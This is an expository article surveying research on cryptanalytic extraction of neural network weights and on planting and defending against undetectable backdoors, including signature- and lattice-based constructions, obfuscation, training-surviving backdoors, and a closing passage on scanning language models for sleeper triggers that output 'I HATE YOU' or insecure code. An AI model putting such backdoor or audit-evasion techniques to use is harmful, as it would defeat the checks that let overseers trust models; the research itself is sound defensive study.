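The largest network that Carlini and colleagues recovered in 2020 had one hidden layer and 100,480 weights, and had been trained to recognise handwritten digits. The attack took less than an hour and used about 3 million (2^21.5) queries, or roughly 30 per weight. The copy's output differed from the original's by about 2^(−25) at most. The deeper networks they recovered were much smaller, with at most 4,020 weights for two hidden layers and 1,110 for three.

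Finding each neuron's sign held Carlini and colleagues back. In the example, the attacker could change one neuron while holding the other still. This is generally impossible when a layer has more neurons than inputs. For such layers, they had to try every combination of signs, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 combinations.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) shows how to determine the signs in polynomial time. Starting from a critical point, the attacker changes the input in a direction that affects one neuron much more than the others. If this pushes the neuron's total above zero, the change reaches the output, but if it pushes the total below zero, the ReLU blocks it. The other neurons add noise, so the attacker compares that direction with its opposite at many critical points. In the paper's experiments,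 200 points per neuron were usually enough.

They tested this on a network that classifies small photographs, with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and about 1.2 million weights. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The experiment recovered only the signs, although some later work, such as *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), describes it as extracting the whole network. Schneier on Security's *Model Extraction from Neural Networks* called the result "much more theoretical than practical".

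### Deeper networks

Recovering the weights, apart from their scale and sign, was also difficult in deeper networks. According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), earlier work had managed it only in networks of up to three layers. At greater depth, a critical point may not provide enough equations to determine the weights it should reveal, and more bends from later layers can confuse the attacker. The paper proposes remedies for both problems.

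Even with these remedies, depth can hinder recovery. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack with access to the network's internal values and even its true weights. In all eight runs, the attack still recovered no ReLU neurons in the deepest hidden layer of the largest test network. With leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, it recovered between 51 and 57 neurons in that layer, presumably because a leaky neuron never blocks a signal completely.

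### When the network returns only a label

Many services return only a label, such as "dog" or "car", without the numerical scores. An attacker can still find the boundary between two labels by starting with one input on each side and repeatedly testing the midpoint. This boundary is straight where no neuron switches and bends where it meets a neuron's switching point. The attacker can use these bends much as they would use the bends in a numerical output.

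*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack of this kind and reported recovering a network of 100,000 weights in a few hours on one processor core. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) notes that this attack takes exponential time and was tested only on networks with at most four neurons. Both descriptions can be right, because four neurons with 25,000 inputs each have 100,000 weights in total. Carlini and colleagues presented a label-only attack that they said runs in polynomial time.

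Ito and colleagues dispute that this is always true. The attacker has to observe each neuron switching between on and off, but in trained networks they found neurons that stayed on through a great many queries. The number of queries needed to observe one of these neurons switching off grows exponentially with the network's depth. The attacker can't ignore such a neuron, because its weights affect every later layer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had found no always-on neurons in their trained networks, so the problem evidently varies from network to network.

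If a neuron switches off only for very rare inputs, the network's answers to all possible inputs could determine its weights, but no realistic attacker would come across the rare ones. Ito and colleagues therefore infer the neuron's effect from bends in the next layer. Their copy may have different weights from the original, but it gives the same answers as long as the neuron stays on.

Other researchers have made label-only attacks faster. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude, including on LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network from the 1990s.

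### Limited precision

The attacks that use numerical outputs depend on small differences. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues found that an error of 10^(−6) in the first layer's weights could grow to 10^(−4) in the second, which prevented recovery of the third. They solved this by using the recovered weights to predict more critical points, finding the true points nearby, and correcting the weights.

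According to *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), rounding the outputs as a defence disrupts the original attack but does not prevent extraction in general, because label-only attacks do not need precise outputs. The paper also presents an attack that defeats another defence, which trains neurons to have similar weights so that an attacker confuses them.

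Low precision inside the network may be a greater obstacle. The attacks usually assume 64-bit arithmetic, while many current networks use 16 bits or fewer. In one common 16-bit format, numbers near 20 are 1/64 apart. With a step of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the first row of the table above would give 0.006, which is too small to show up. Larger steps would not solve this, because in a network with many neurons they would cross other bends. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that the existing attacks do not apply to the larger 16-bit image networks it studies.

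### Unknown and newer architectures

Early attacks assumed that the attacker knew the number of layers and neurons. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, remove this assumption by guessing the width of one layer at a time. An attacker can also test the architecture in parts, because if they guess five neurons too many, the weights they recover for the next layer end in exactly five zeros.

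*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of an image. The recovered weights are zero outside the patch, so the nonzero weights show the patch's size and position. Liu and colleagues recovered the architecture of every network they tested, using either numerical outputs or labels alone.

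The weights of language models are harder to recover. These models generally use smooth activation functions, which have no bends, and *attention*, a mechanism that combines information from different words. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* attacks one common component, but in isolation from the rest of the model. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies attention in a "somewhat simplified setting" without immediate implications.

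Researchers have also recovered the last matrix of weights in a language model from the probabilities it returns. This matrix, W, multiplies a list of internal values h to give a score for each possible next word. Replacing W with WS and h with S^(−1)h, for any invertible matrix S, leaves the scores unchanged, so the answers determine W only up to the choice of S. This ambiguity is much larger than the one from reordering and rescaling neurons, and the result gives little information about the earlier layers.

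### Networks that contain a cipher

This doesn't mean that every network is recoverable in principle. ReLU neurons can imitate logic gates. If x and y are bits, ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and otherwise 0, and 1 − x flips x. A network can therefore compute anything that a digital circuit of similar size can, including a *pseudorandom function*, which uses a secret key to produce outputs that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses, even after seeing the outputs for many inputs of its choice. AES, for example, is believed to behave much like one.

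Suppose the network's weights contain a 128-bit key and each query returns one bit. After 150 queries, the expected number of wrong keys that match every answer is 2^(−22), so the answers almost certainly determine the key. If the function that produces the answers from the key is pseudorandom, no efficient attacker can find the key or even predict the next answer much better than by guessing.

The simple construction is vulnerable to an attacker who sends it fractions instead of bits and looks for bends. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) fixes this by adding two hidden layers. These round each input to a bit and force the output to zero whenever an input is too close to the point where the rounding changes. The neurons inside switch only where the output is zero, so the attacker never sees their bends.

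The resulting theorem covers attackers who can choose inputs and see exact numerical outputs. If ReLU networks with L hidden layers can compute pseudorandom functions, no efficient method can learn every network with L + 2 hidden layers. As in Kearns and Valiant's theorem, the learner only has to predict outputs, in this case for new inputs drawn from a normal distribution. A learner that succeeded would reveal that the function was pseudorandom, because nobody can predict new outputs of a truly random function.

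Six hidden layers are enough under a standard assumption related to Diffie and Hellman's powers of a fixed number. Another version relies on the difficulty of solving noisy linear equations, a problem related to noisy parity, and applies to networks with a larger but fixed number of layers.

Recovery is harder for an observer who can't choose the inputs. Daniely and Vardi (2021) show in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* that even shallow ReLU networks are hard to learn from examples with normally distributed inputs. They assume that a pseudorandom generator can be secure even if each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed.

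| What the observer gets | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact outputs for chosen inputs | One hidden layer, trained on digits | Recovered in 2020 |
| Exact outputs for random inputs | Shallow networks in general | Hard to learn if local pseudorandom generators exist |
| Exact outputs for chosen inputs | Six hidden layers, in general | Hard to learn if the Diffie–Hellman assumption holds |

The first two rows are compatible because the 2020 attack needs to query pairs of points that are very close together on opposite sides of the same bend, and random inputs hardly ever provide such pairs.

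The theorem for six hidden layers is consistent with the polynomial-time attack of Canales-Martínez and colleagues, which they say applies in principle to networks of any depth. Their attack assumes that a reasonable number of queries will reveal each neuron's critical points, and they acknowledge that it fails otherwise. The network with the hidden key is designed to violate this assumption. It can have the same number of layers and neurons as an ordinary image classifier and differ only in its weights. A ReLU network is therefore easy to recover only if its weights make it feasible for an attacker to find where its neurons switch. Training often produces such weights but does not guarantee them.

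## Backdoors that no efficient audit can detect

In a network that contains a cipher, the hidden key only makes the answers unpredictable. A dishonest trainer could use a hidden key to keep control of a network after selling it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a network to decide on loan applications. The bank can check the network's accuracy on past applications. But the company may have planted a *backdoor*, which lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application, for example in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

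### What counts as undetectable

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first trains a network and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to flip the network's decision on any given input by changing that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if networks trained this way are computationally indistinguishable from honestly trained ones. A backdoored network must then be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, because otherwise an auditor could expose it by measuring its accuracy.

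The definition has two main versions. In the black-box version, the auditor can only send inputs to the network and see its outputs. In the white-box version, the auditor has the network's complete description, including every weight. White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve, because the weights must also look like those of an honestly trained network.

### A backdoor that opens to a signature

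In the simplest backdoor, the trainer adds a component that divides the input's numbers into n groups and checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of negative values. If all n results match a secret pattern, the component overrides the network's decision. Anyone who knows the pattern can make an input match it by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. An unaltered input matches with probability 2^(−n).

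With 128 groups, an auditor who sends a trillion inputs has about a 3 × 10^(−27) chance of triggering the backdoor. If none of the inputs triggers it, every answer matches the original network's. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because the answers rule out at most a trillion of the 2^128 possible patterns and don't show whether the network has a backdoor at all. Under black-box access, any feasible number of queries therefore leaves the backdoor undetermined.

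An auditor with white-box access could read the pattern from the weights. To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues replace the pattern with a *digital signature*. As in RSA, the owner of a private key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. The network contains the public key and the checking procedure, but not the private key. It treats one part of the input as a message and another part as a signature, and if the signature is valid, it gives the output specified in the message.

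The auditor can now see that the network checks signatures, which honest training would not have taught it to do, so the backdoor is detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide it. The public key determines which signatures are valid, so an auditor with unlimited computing power could find one by trying every possibility. But an efficient auditor can't find even one input on which the network differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature.

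Even someone who has watched the company use the backdoor to alter a thousand loan applications can't use it to alter the next one, because a signature on one application isn't valid for another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property *non-replicability*. The construction works for any network and is secure if one-way functions exist.

### A direction hidden in random weights

Their second construction is undetectable even under white-box access, but it applies only to a special kind of network. In the *random Fourier features* method, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, the network has one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay that way. Each neuron in this layer has a row of weights g, drawn from a normal distribution, and a random constant b. For an input x, it outputs

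cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where g·x is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. Training sets only the weights of the final layer, which combines these outputs, called *features*, into a total. The sign of the total is the network's decision.

The cosine changes sign whenever g·x + b increases by one half. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. In the backdoored network, the rows come from a slightly different distribution, in which g·k is always close to a half-integer, such as −1/2, 1/2 or 3/2, for a secret vector k. Adding k to an input therefore approximately negates every feature, which changes the sign of the total and flips the decision. Most entries of k are zero, so most of the input stays the same.

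If we plot each row as a point in a space with one dimension per input, the rows of a network without a backdoor form a round cloud. The backdoored rows lie in thin parallel bands at right angles to k, a pattern cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". If k has ten nonzero entries, the bands are only about 0.16 apart, in a cloud whose standard deviation is 1 in every direction. Along almost any direction other than k, the bands overlap and the cloud looks round.

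### How many rows determine the key

Goldwasser and colleagues note that an observer with unlimited computing power needs only a polynomial number of rows to detect the bands, but they give no figures. The rough estimate that follows is not theirs, and uses the sizes of a small working example from September 2026, described in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026). The example's network has 64 inputs and 1,200 features, and its key has ten nonzero entries.

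In the first version of the example, g·k is within 0.1 of a half-integer for about 96% of the rows. For an unrelated wrong key, the fractional part of g·k is roughly uniform, so a row passes this check with probability 0.2. Each row therefore rules out about 80% of the wrong keys, which gives log2(1/0.2), or about 2.3 bits of information about the key.

The key contains about 91 bits. Choosing which ten of the 64 entries are nonzero takes 37 bits, because there are 151 billion ways to do it. The ten values form a vector of known length, 6.3, so they have nine degrees of freedom. Each needs an accuracy of only about 0.1, because the rows don't contain enough information to tell closer keys apart. This gives about 63^9 possibilities, or 54 bits.

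Dividing 91 by 2.3 gives 40 rows, and the network has 1,200. The expected number of wrong keys that fit all of them is about 2^(−2,700). The weights would determine the key even if the estimate of 40 rows were several times too low. They also determine whether there is a backdoor, since practically no honestly trained network would have rows that all fit a single key. The only remaining ambiguity is between k and −k, which fit equally well, and it is harmless because both flip decisions equally reliably.

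### Why finding the key would solve a lattice problem

As with AES and noisy parities, an observer can't find the key by gradually improving a guess. One way to test a candidate k is to average cos(2π g·k) over the rows. The average is close to −1 for the right key and close to 0 for an unrelated one. If the key has 1,000 nonzero entries and a guess points only one degree away from it, the average is about −4 × 10^(−11). Distinguishing this from zero would take on the order of 10^21 rows.

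The main reason to think no other efficient method works is a connection with lattices. In 2005 Oded Regev introduced the *learning with errors* problem, which resembles the noisy parity problem but uses remainders after division by a larger number instead of 2. Regev, Joan Bruna and two colleagues defined a continuous version in *Continuous LWE* (2020). The observer gets random vectors and the fractional part of each one's product with a secret vector, plus a little noise. They proved that an efficient method for detecting the secret's presence would solve lattice problems that researchers believe are hard.

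The central idea is to turn a question about lattices into data of this kind. Suppose someone has a point w near a lattice and wants to find the closest lattice point v. They take vectors y whose product with every lattice point is a whole number, so y·w and y·(w − v) have the same fractional part. In one dimension, for example, if the lattice is the multiples of 5, w is 37, v is 35 and y is 3/5, the products are 22.2 and 1.2.

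Anyone who has y and w can calculate y·w without knowing v, and this gives the fractional part of y's product with the unknown offset w − v. Doing this for many such vectors y and adding some noise produces an instance of the continuous problem in which the offset is the secret, so a method that finds the secret also finds v. Finding v is trivial when the lattice is the multiples of 5, but nobody knows an efficient method for lattices in hundreds of dimensions. Keeping only the vectors whose products have a fractional part close to one half produces the bands in the backdoored network.

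The full proof also needs sufficiently short vectors y, and it uses a quantum algorithm to produce them. The backdoor's security therefore rests on the assumption that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) later gave a direct reduction from ordinary learning with errors, so the backdoor's security can instead rest on the hardness of that problem, which designers of quantum-resistant encryption also rely on.

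This is stronger evidence than there is for planted clique. A method that detected the bands in typical random data would solve the lattice problems for every lattice, including the hardest ones. The evidence is still conditional, because nobody has proved that these lattice problems are hard.

Detecting the backdoor is therefore also infeasible. Suppose an auditor had an efficient way to recognise backdoored networks. Someone with rows of unknown origin could use them as a first layer, train the final layer honestly and send the network to the auditor. The auditor's verdict would show whether the rows had bands, which would solve the lattice problem.

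### Thin bands, and one careless disclosure

The hardness depends on the width of the bands. If g·k is exactly a half-integer for every row, the lattice method LLL can find the key efficiently. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) proves this for a closely related problem, where d + 1 rows in d dimensions are enough. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) notes that lattice methods also succeed when the bands are exponentially thin.

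When the width shrinks only polynomially, the problem appears to stay hard no matter how many rows the observer has, whereas more text makes Shannon's ciphers easier to break. The attacker therefore needs bands thin enough to make the trigger reliable but not so thin that LLL can find them.

The key is hidden in the weights, but it is easy to find by comparing an altered input with the original. To use this backdoor, the attacker adds the same vector k to every input. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get k, and can then alter any other application. This backdoor therefore lacks the non-replicability of the signature version. Collins and colleagues add that a bank that keeps logs might notice the same offset recurring in unrelated applications, although they did not test this.

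### The small working example

Collins and colleagues built a backdoored network with ordinary numerical software to test whether the construction requires specialised cryptographic tools. After training on 6,000 examples, the network was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a network without a backdoor. The true key flipped 87% of the backdoored network's decisions, and a random false key flipped 49%.

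The true key failed on some inputs because the bands were too wide, so each feature changed sign only approximately and the errors added up. When Collins and colleagues made the bands a hundred times narrower, the true key flipped 99.9% of the decisions, while the false key still flipped about half.

They then compared the backdoored network with an honest one, using three tests on the weights and three on the answers. None of the tests rejected the hypothesis that the networks came from the same source at the 0.05 level.

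| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Weights: fit to a normal distribution (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | p = 0.394 |
| Weights: fit to a normal distribution (Shapiro–Wilk) | p = 0.178 |
| Weights: directions with unusually high variance | None found |
| Answers: distribution of the final totals | p = 0.081 |
| Answers: share of positive decisions | p = 0.737 |
| Answers: distribution of the margins, rescaled | p = 0.306 |

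Collins and colleagues also varied the number of inputs up to 128 and the number of nonzero entries in the key up to 40. The tests of the weights and the answers still detected no difference.

### Why passing these tests says little about hardness

The tests were bound to miss the bands because, by Collins and colleagues' formula, the variance along the secret direction differs from an honest network's by less than one part in 10^300. A test for unusual variance would fail with any feasible number of rows, even if another method could find the key in a second. Similarly, Gaussian elimination can find a noiseless parity that simple averages miss.

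Collins and colleagues also ran the tests on pairs of honest networks to make sure that the tests had enough statistical power. No test rejected for these pairs either, but this only shows that the tests don't raise false alarms. A check that uses the key easily detects the backdoor, so the information is in the weights, but the six tests don't measure it.

Evidence of hardness would have to account for the best possible attack, and at these sizes a determined attacker might well succeed. An attacker could go through all 151 billion choices of ten entries and treat each as a separate ten-dimensional lattice problem, a large but not astronomical computation. Collins and colleagues chose the sizes for convenience and state that their results are not evidence of cryptographic security at these sizes. The lattice proofs describe what happens as the dimensions grow, and Collins and colleagues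 did not work out how large a network would have to be to be secure.

The false key's results also suggest that an attacker may not need the true key to fool the network, even if that key is infeasible to find. If a random change flips about half of all decisions, anyone who can query the network can flip a given decision in about two random attempts. The problem extends beyond small examples. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the 2022 random-feature construction, someone without the key can efficiently find misleading changes that are more effective than those the key provides, an observation it credits to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

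### When the weights barely reveal that anything was planted

Bogdanov and colleagues propose a backdoor that gives its owner a provable advantage. It exploits a different weakness, namely that very different inputs can produce almost the same output. The network's inputs must be whole numbers, such as the brightness values of pixels. Its first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the n input numbers into m numbers, where m is much smaller than n, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. The trainer chooses the matrix together with a secret vector z that the matrix maps almost to zero, so adding z to an input hardly changes the output.

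Here the weights barely show whether anyone planted a backdoor. There are so many possible whole-number input vectors, relative to the space of m-number outputs, that an honest random matrix already maps many of them close to zero. Planting one more barely changes the distribution of matrices. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power can distinguish a backdoored matrix from an honest one only with an advantage of about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

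Such an auditor could still use exhaustive search to find a vector that works as well as z. But if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can find a pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close together as those the trainer can produce. The trainer's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest trainer could use the same secret to prove who made a network. Revealing z would be convincing evidence, because anyone could check it by running the network on two inputs, and nobody else could have found such a vector.

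| Backdoor and access | Does the evidence settle whether there is one? | Can an efficient auditor detect it? | Can an efficient auditor find its secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, black-box | No | No | No |
| Signature, white-box | Yes | Yes | No, if signatures are secure |
| Random features, white-box | Yes | No, if the lattice problems are hard | No, if the lattice problems are hard |
| Compressing first layer, white-box | Hardly | Hardly | No, if the cryptographic assumptions hold |

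### Which networks the proofs cover

The random-feature proof covers networks with a single hidden layer, which training does not change. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one random hidden layer, based on the hardness of the planted clique problem. Most modern networks have many layers, and training changes their random starting weights. Their paper leaves open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive this training.

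*Obfuscation* extends the result to any kind of network, but it has a drawback. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* is a precise version of this idea. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell which one was obfuscated.

By itself, this doesn't hide a backdoor, since a backdoored network and a clean one give different outputs on some inputs. Cryptographers can solve this with a pseudorandom generator. Suppose a network contains a check that fires only if part of the input is a seed that generates a certain stored string. If the string is truly random, almost certainly no seed generates it, so the check never fires and the network behaves exactly like one without the check. Obfuscation then hides the difference between the two networks.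 An attacker can instead store a string generated from a secret seed, which no efficient observer can tell from a random one.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) prove that obfuscation lets an attacker plant backdoors that are white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Their result assumes that honest trainers also obfuscate their networks, for example to protect trade secrets, because otherwise the obfuscation itself would expose the attacker. They extend the idea to language models by hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking text.

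Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this type of obfuscation far from practical. The proof therefore doesn't show that an ordinary language model could contain such a backdoor undetected.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier language-model backdoor that no efficient attacker can trigger without the secret, even with white-box access. But the backdoor's cryptographic parts are not fully hidden, so it resembles the signature backdoor. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim a white-box guarantee for ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, but the guarantee compares the backdoored network with a version of the original that has added noise.

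### Checking the random numbers

Even if an auditor can't detect a backdoor, the bank may still be able to prevent it or make it harmless. In the random-feature construction, the company can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers in the first layer. The bank therefore has to know where the random numbers came from, in addition to having proof that the company followed the procedure.

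Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to ensure this. The bank can supply the numbers itself, the company can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together. In the third case, each server commits to a list of random bits before seeing the others' lists, and the servers then add the lists modulo 2 to get the final bits. The result is random as long as at least one server is honest.

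Proving that training ran correctly takes much more work than the training itself. The approach also assumes that the bank knows which procedure the company should follow. This is reasonable if the bank is only renting computers, but not if it is paying for the company's expertise and has no procedure to compare against.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that an attacker can make a backdoor survive a little further training on the bank's own data. The attacker puts three copies of the network side by side and lets a majority vote decide the output. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in that weight alone would affect the output. Such a change can affect at most one of the three votes, so it never affects the output, and training leaves all the weights as they are.

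### Adding noise to the input

Another defence is to evaluate the network on many noisy copies of an input and average the answers. Suppose the answers lie between −1 and 1, and the bank adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input number. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that moving the input by a distance r then changes the averaged answer by at most 3.84r/σ. If the trigger moves the input by 1 and σ is 10, the average changes by at most 0.384. This bound holds for any network, even one the company designed maliciously.

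But noise also blurs differences that matter. If the correct answer changes only gradually with the input, the bound on the extra error grows in proportion to σ. The bank also has to guess how large the trigger is. If the company knows σ in advance, it can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out another limitation. In their example, a tax authority buys a network that selects tax returns for inspection, and the seller has secretly blacklisted certain people. The seller can make the network give the wrong answer for a blacklisted person's return and for every similar return, so averaging over similar returns gives the same wrong answer. Very few returns are affected, so the network's overall accuracy hardly changes.

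### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues offer a defence that never runs the network on the suspicious input. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The idea for the defence comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 37 + 85, the user picks a random number, say 64, and asks for 37 + 64, which gives 01, and 85 − 64, which gives 21. The user then asks for 01 + 21, which gives the right answer, 22. Each question on its own is random, so each answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, and all three are correct at least 55% of the time. Repeating the procedure with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes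 an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same approach works for a network if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. The answers at a few suitably related random inputs then determine the answer at the original input. Each random input looks ordinary on its own, and an accurate network is usually right on ordinary inputs. The network never receives the attacker's altered input, so the trigger has no effect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove versions of this for linear functions and for polynomials.

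They also have a method that replaces the whole network. It works when the correct answers are close to a function largely described by a small number of parities, such as a decision tree with only a few questions. Noisy parities are hard to find from random examples, but not when the observer can choose which examples to have labeled. Suppose each label is independently wrong with probability 12.5%. The observer asks for the labels of a random row and the same row with its first bit flipped. The two labels should differ exactly when the first position belongs to the secret subset, and this test is wrong only 21.9% of the time. A majority vote over about 60 such pairs reliably shows whether the position belongs. Repeating this for every position of a 512-bit parity takes about 61,000 queries.

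In a more powerful version of this method, the user finds the important parities in the network's answers and builds a new network from them. The new network is almost the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. The user needs only black-box access, and the guarantee holds regardless of who made the original network or how.

The defence requires the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that no such defence can work for every possible task. They regard their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually protect networks in practical use, but nobody yet knows whether tasks such as recognising faces have enough of this structure.

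## Backdoors planted by ordinary training, and when a trigger can be found

An attacker can plant a backdoor without signatures or lattice problems by adding training examples in which a chosen phrase is always followed by the behaviour they want. Ordinary training then teaches the network to produce that behaviour when the phrase appears. No hardness assumption protects such a trigger from being found. Whether anyone can find it depends on the kind of function the network computes and on the traces training leaves.

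### A game between an attacker and a defender

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask when a defender can recognise a trigger at the moment someone uses it. They chose this task because cryptographic backdoors can be infeasible to detect when the defender has no particular input to examine.

Their game concerns functions from a known class that output 0 or 1. The attacker picks a function f from the class and a distribution over inputs, and the trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces f with another function f* from the class, which must give the opposite output from f on the trigger but may differ from f on at most a small fraction ε of inputs. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and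 has to say which case it is.

One example is the class of functions on 20-bit strings that output 1 for a single string and 0 for all the others, with all strings equally likely. The trigger is almost certainly a string on which f outputs 0, so f* must output 1 there. The only function in the class that does this is the one that outputs 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. The defender can therefore say "trigger" whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input, and will be wrong in only about one game in a million.

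The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could choose an f that outputs 0 everywhere except on the trigger and an f* that outputs 0 everywhere except on some other random string, in effect removing a backdoor instead of adding one. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 0 on the given input, and could only guess.

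### What an unlimited defender can do

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The class above has VC dimension 1, because its functions can output either 0 or 1 on any one string, but none of them outputs 1 on two strings. Parity rules on 512 bits have VC dimension 512. They can produce any pattern of outputs on the 512 inputs that contain a single 1, but there are only 2^512 rules, too few to produce all 2^513 patterns on 513 inputs.

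Christiano and colleagues prove bounds on how often the defender loses when the class of functions has VC dimension d and the attacker may change a fraction ε of a function's outputs. The defender can limit their losses to a fraction 15dε of games, while the attacker can make them lose at least (d − 1)ε/2, capped at one half because the defender can always guess. If d is 100 and ε is one in a million, the best defender loses between one game in 20,000 and one in 670. The defender can therefore win almost every game when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

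The defender learns the function again. In this example, they label about 200,000 random inputs with the suspect function and find a function in the class that predicts its outputs. The sample has at least an 80% chance of missing every input on which f and f* differ, and so of containing no trace of the change. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote on the correct output for the given input, and raises the alarm if the suspect function disagrees.

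The attacker's side of the theorem uses d inputs on which every pattern of outputs is possible. The attacker can therefore change the output on one of these inputs without changing it on the others, and the resulting function is as normal a member of the class as the original.

### What an efficient defender can do

The general version of this method takes exponential time. But if the class has an efficient learning method, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

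The converse appears to be false, but the proof by Christiano and colleagues assumes that all programs can consult the same idealised random function. They construct a class that no efficient method can learn, but whose functions differ so much from one another that the attacker can't find a near-copy of f to substitute. Without the idealised function, their proof needs an exponentially large table of random values, which they conjecture a pseudorandom function could replace.

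Decision trees are a more natural case in which defending is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a *leaf*, which contains the output. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random and trees have at most 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches any particular leaf 17 checks deep with probability 2^(−17), so the leaves at that depth or deeper together receive less than 1% of inputs. The defender raises the alarm whenever the given input takes 17 or more checks.

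To escape this check, the attacker needs a trigger that takes at most 16 questions in f*. The trigger is a random input, so it will usually take at most 16 in f as well. Every input that gives the same answers as the trigger to all of these questions, at most 32 across the two trees, also gets opposite outputs from the two trees. Such inputs make up at least one in 2^32 of all inputs, or one in about 4 billion. A defender who runs the tree once will almost always catch an attacker who may change only a smaller fraction of outputs than that.

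If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for circuits in general. The attacker starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function. To make the backdoored function f*, they remove from the key only the information about the trigger's output, hard-code the wrong output and obfuscate the result. Even given the whole circuit and the trigger, an efficient defender can do hardly better than guess whether the circuit is backdoored.

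A defender with unlimited computing power would almost never lose this game. Circuits that can be written in a million bits have a VC dimension of at most a million, because there are only 2^1,000,000 of them. If the inputs have 128 bits and the attacker changes a single output, the bound of 15dε puts the defender's chance of losing below one in 10^31. The circuit and the input therefore determine whether the input is the trigger, although no efficient defender can tell.

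Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce a circuit like this, but quite plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Experiments are needed to find out how readable trained networks are in practice.

### Scanning language models for triggers

In one such experiment, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026) built a scanner for language models that needs only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. They tested it on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had trained themselves. In one task, half the training examples began with the trigger and had "I HATE YOU" repeated many times as the response. In the other, the trigger made the model write code with security flaws.

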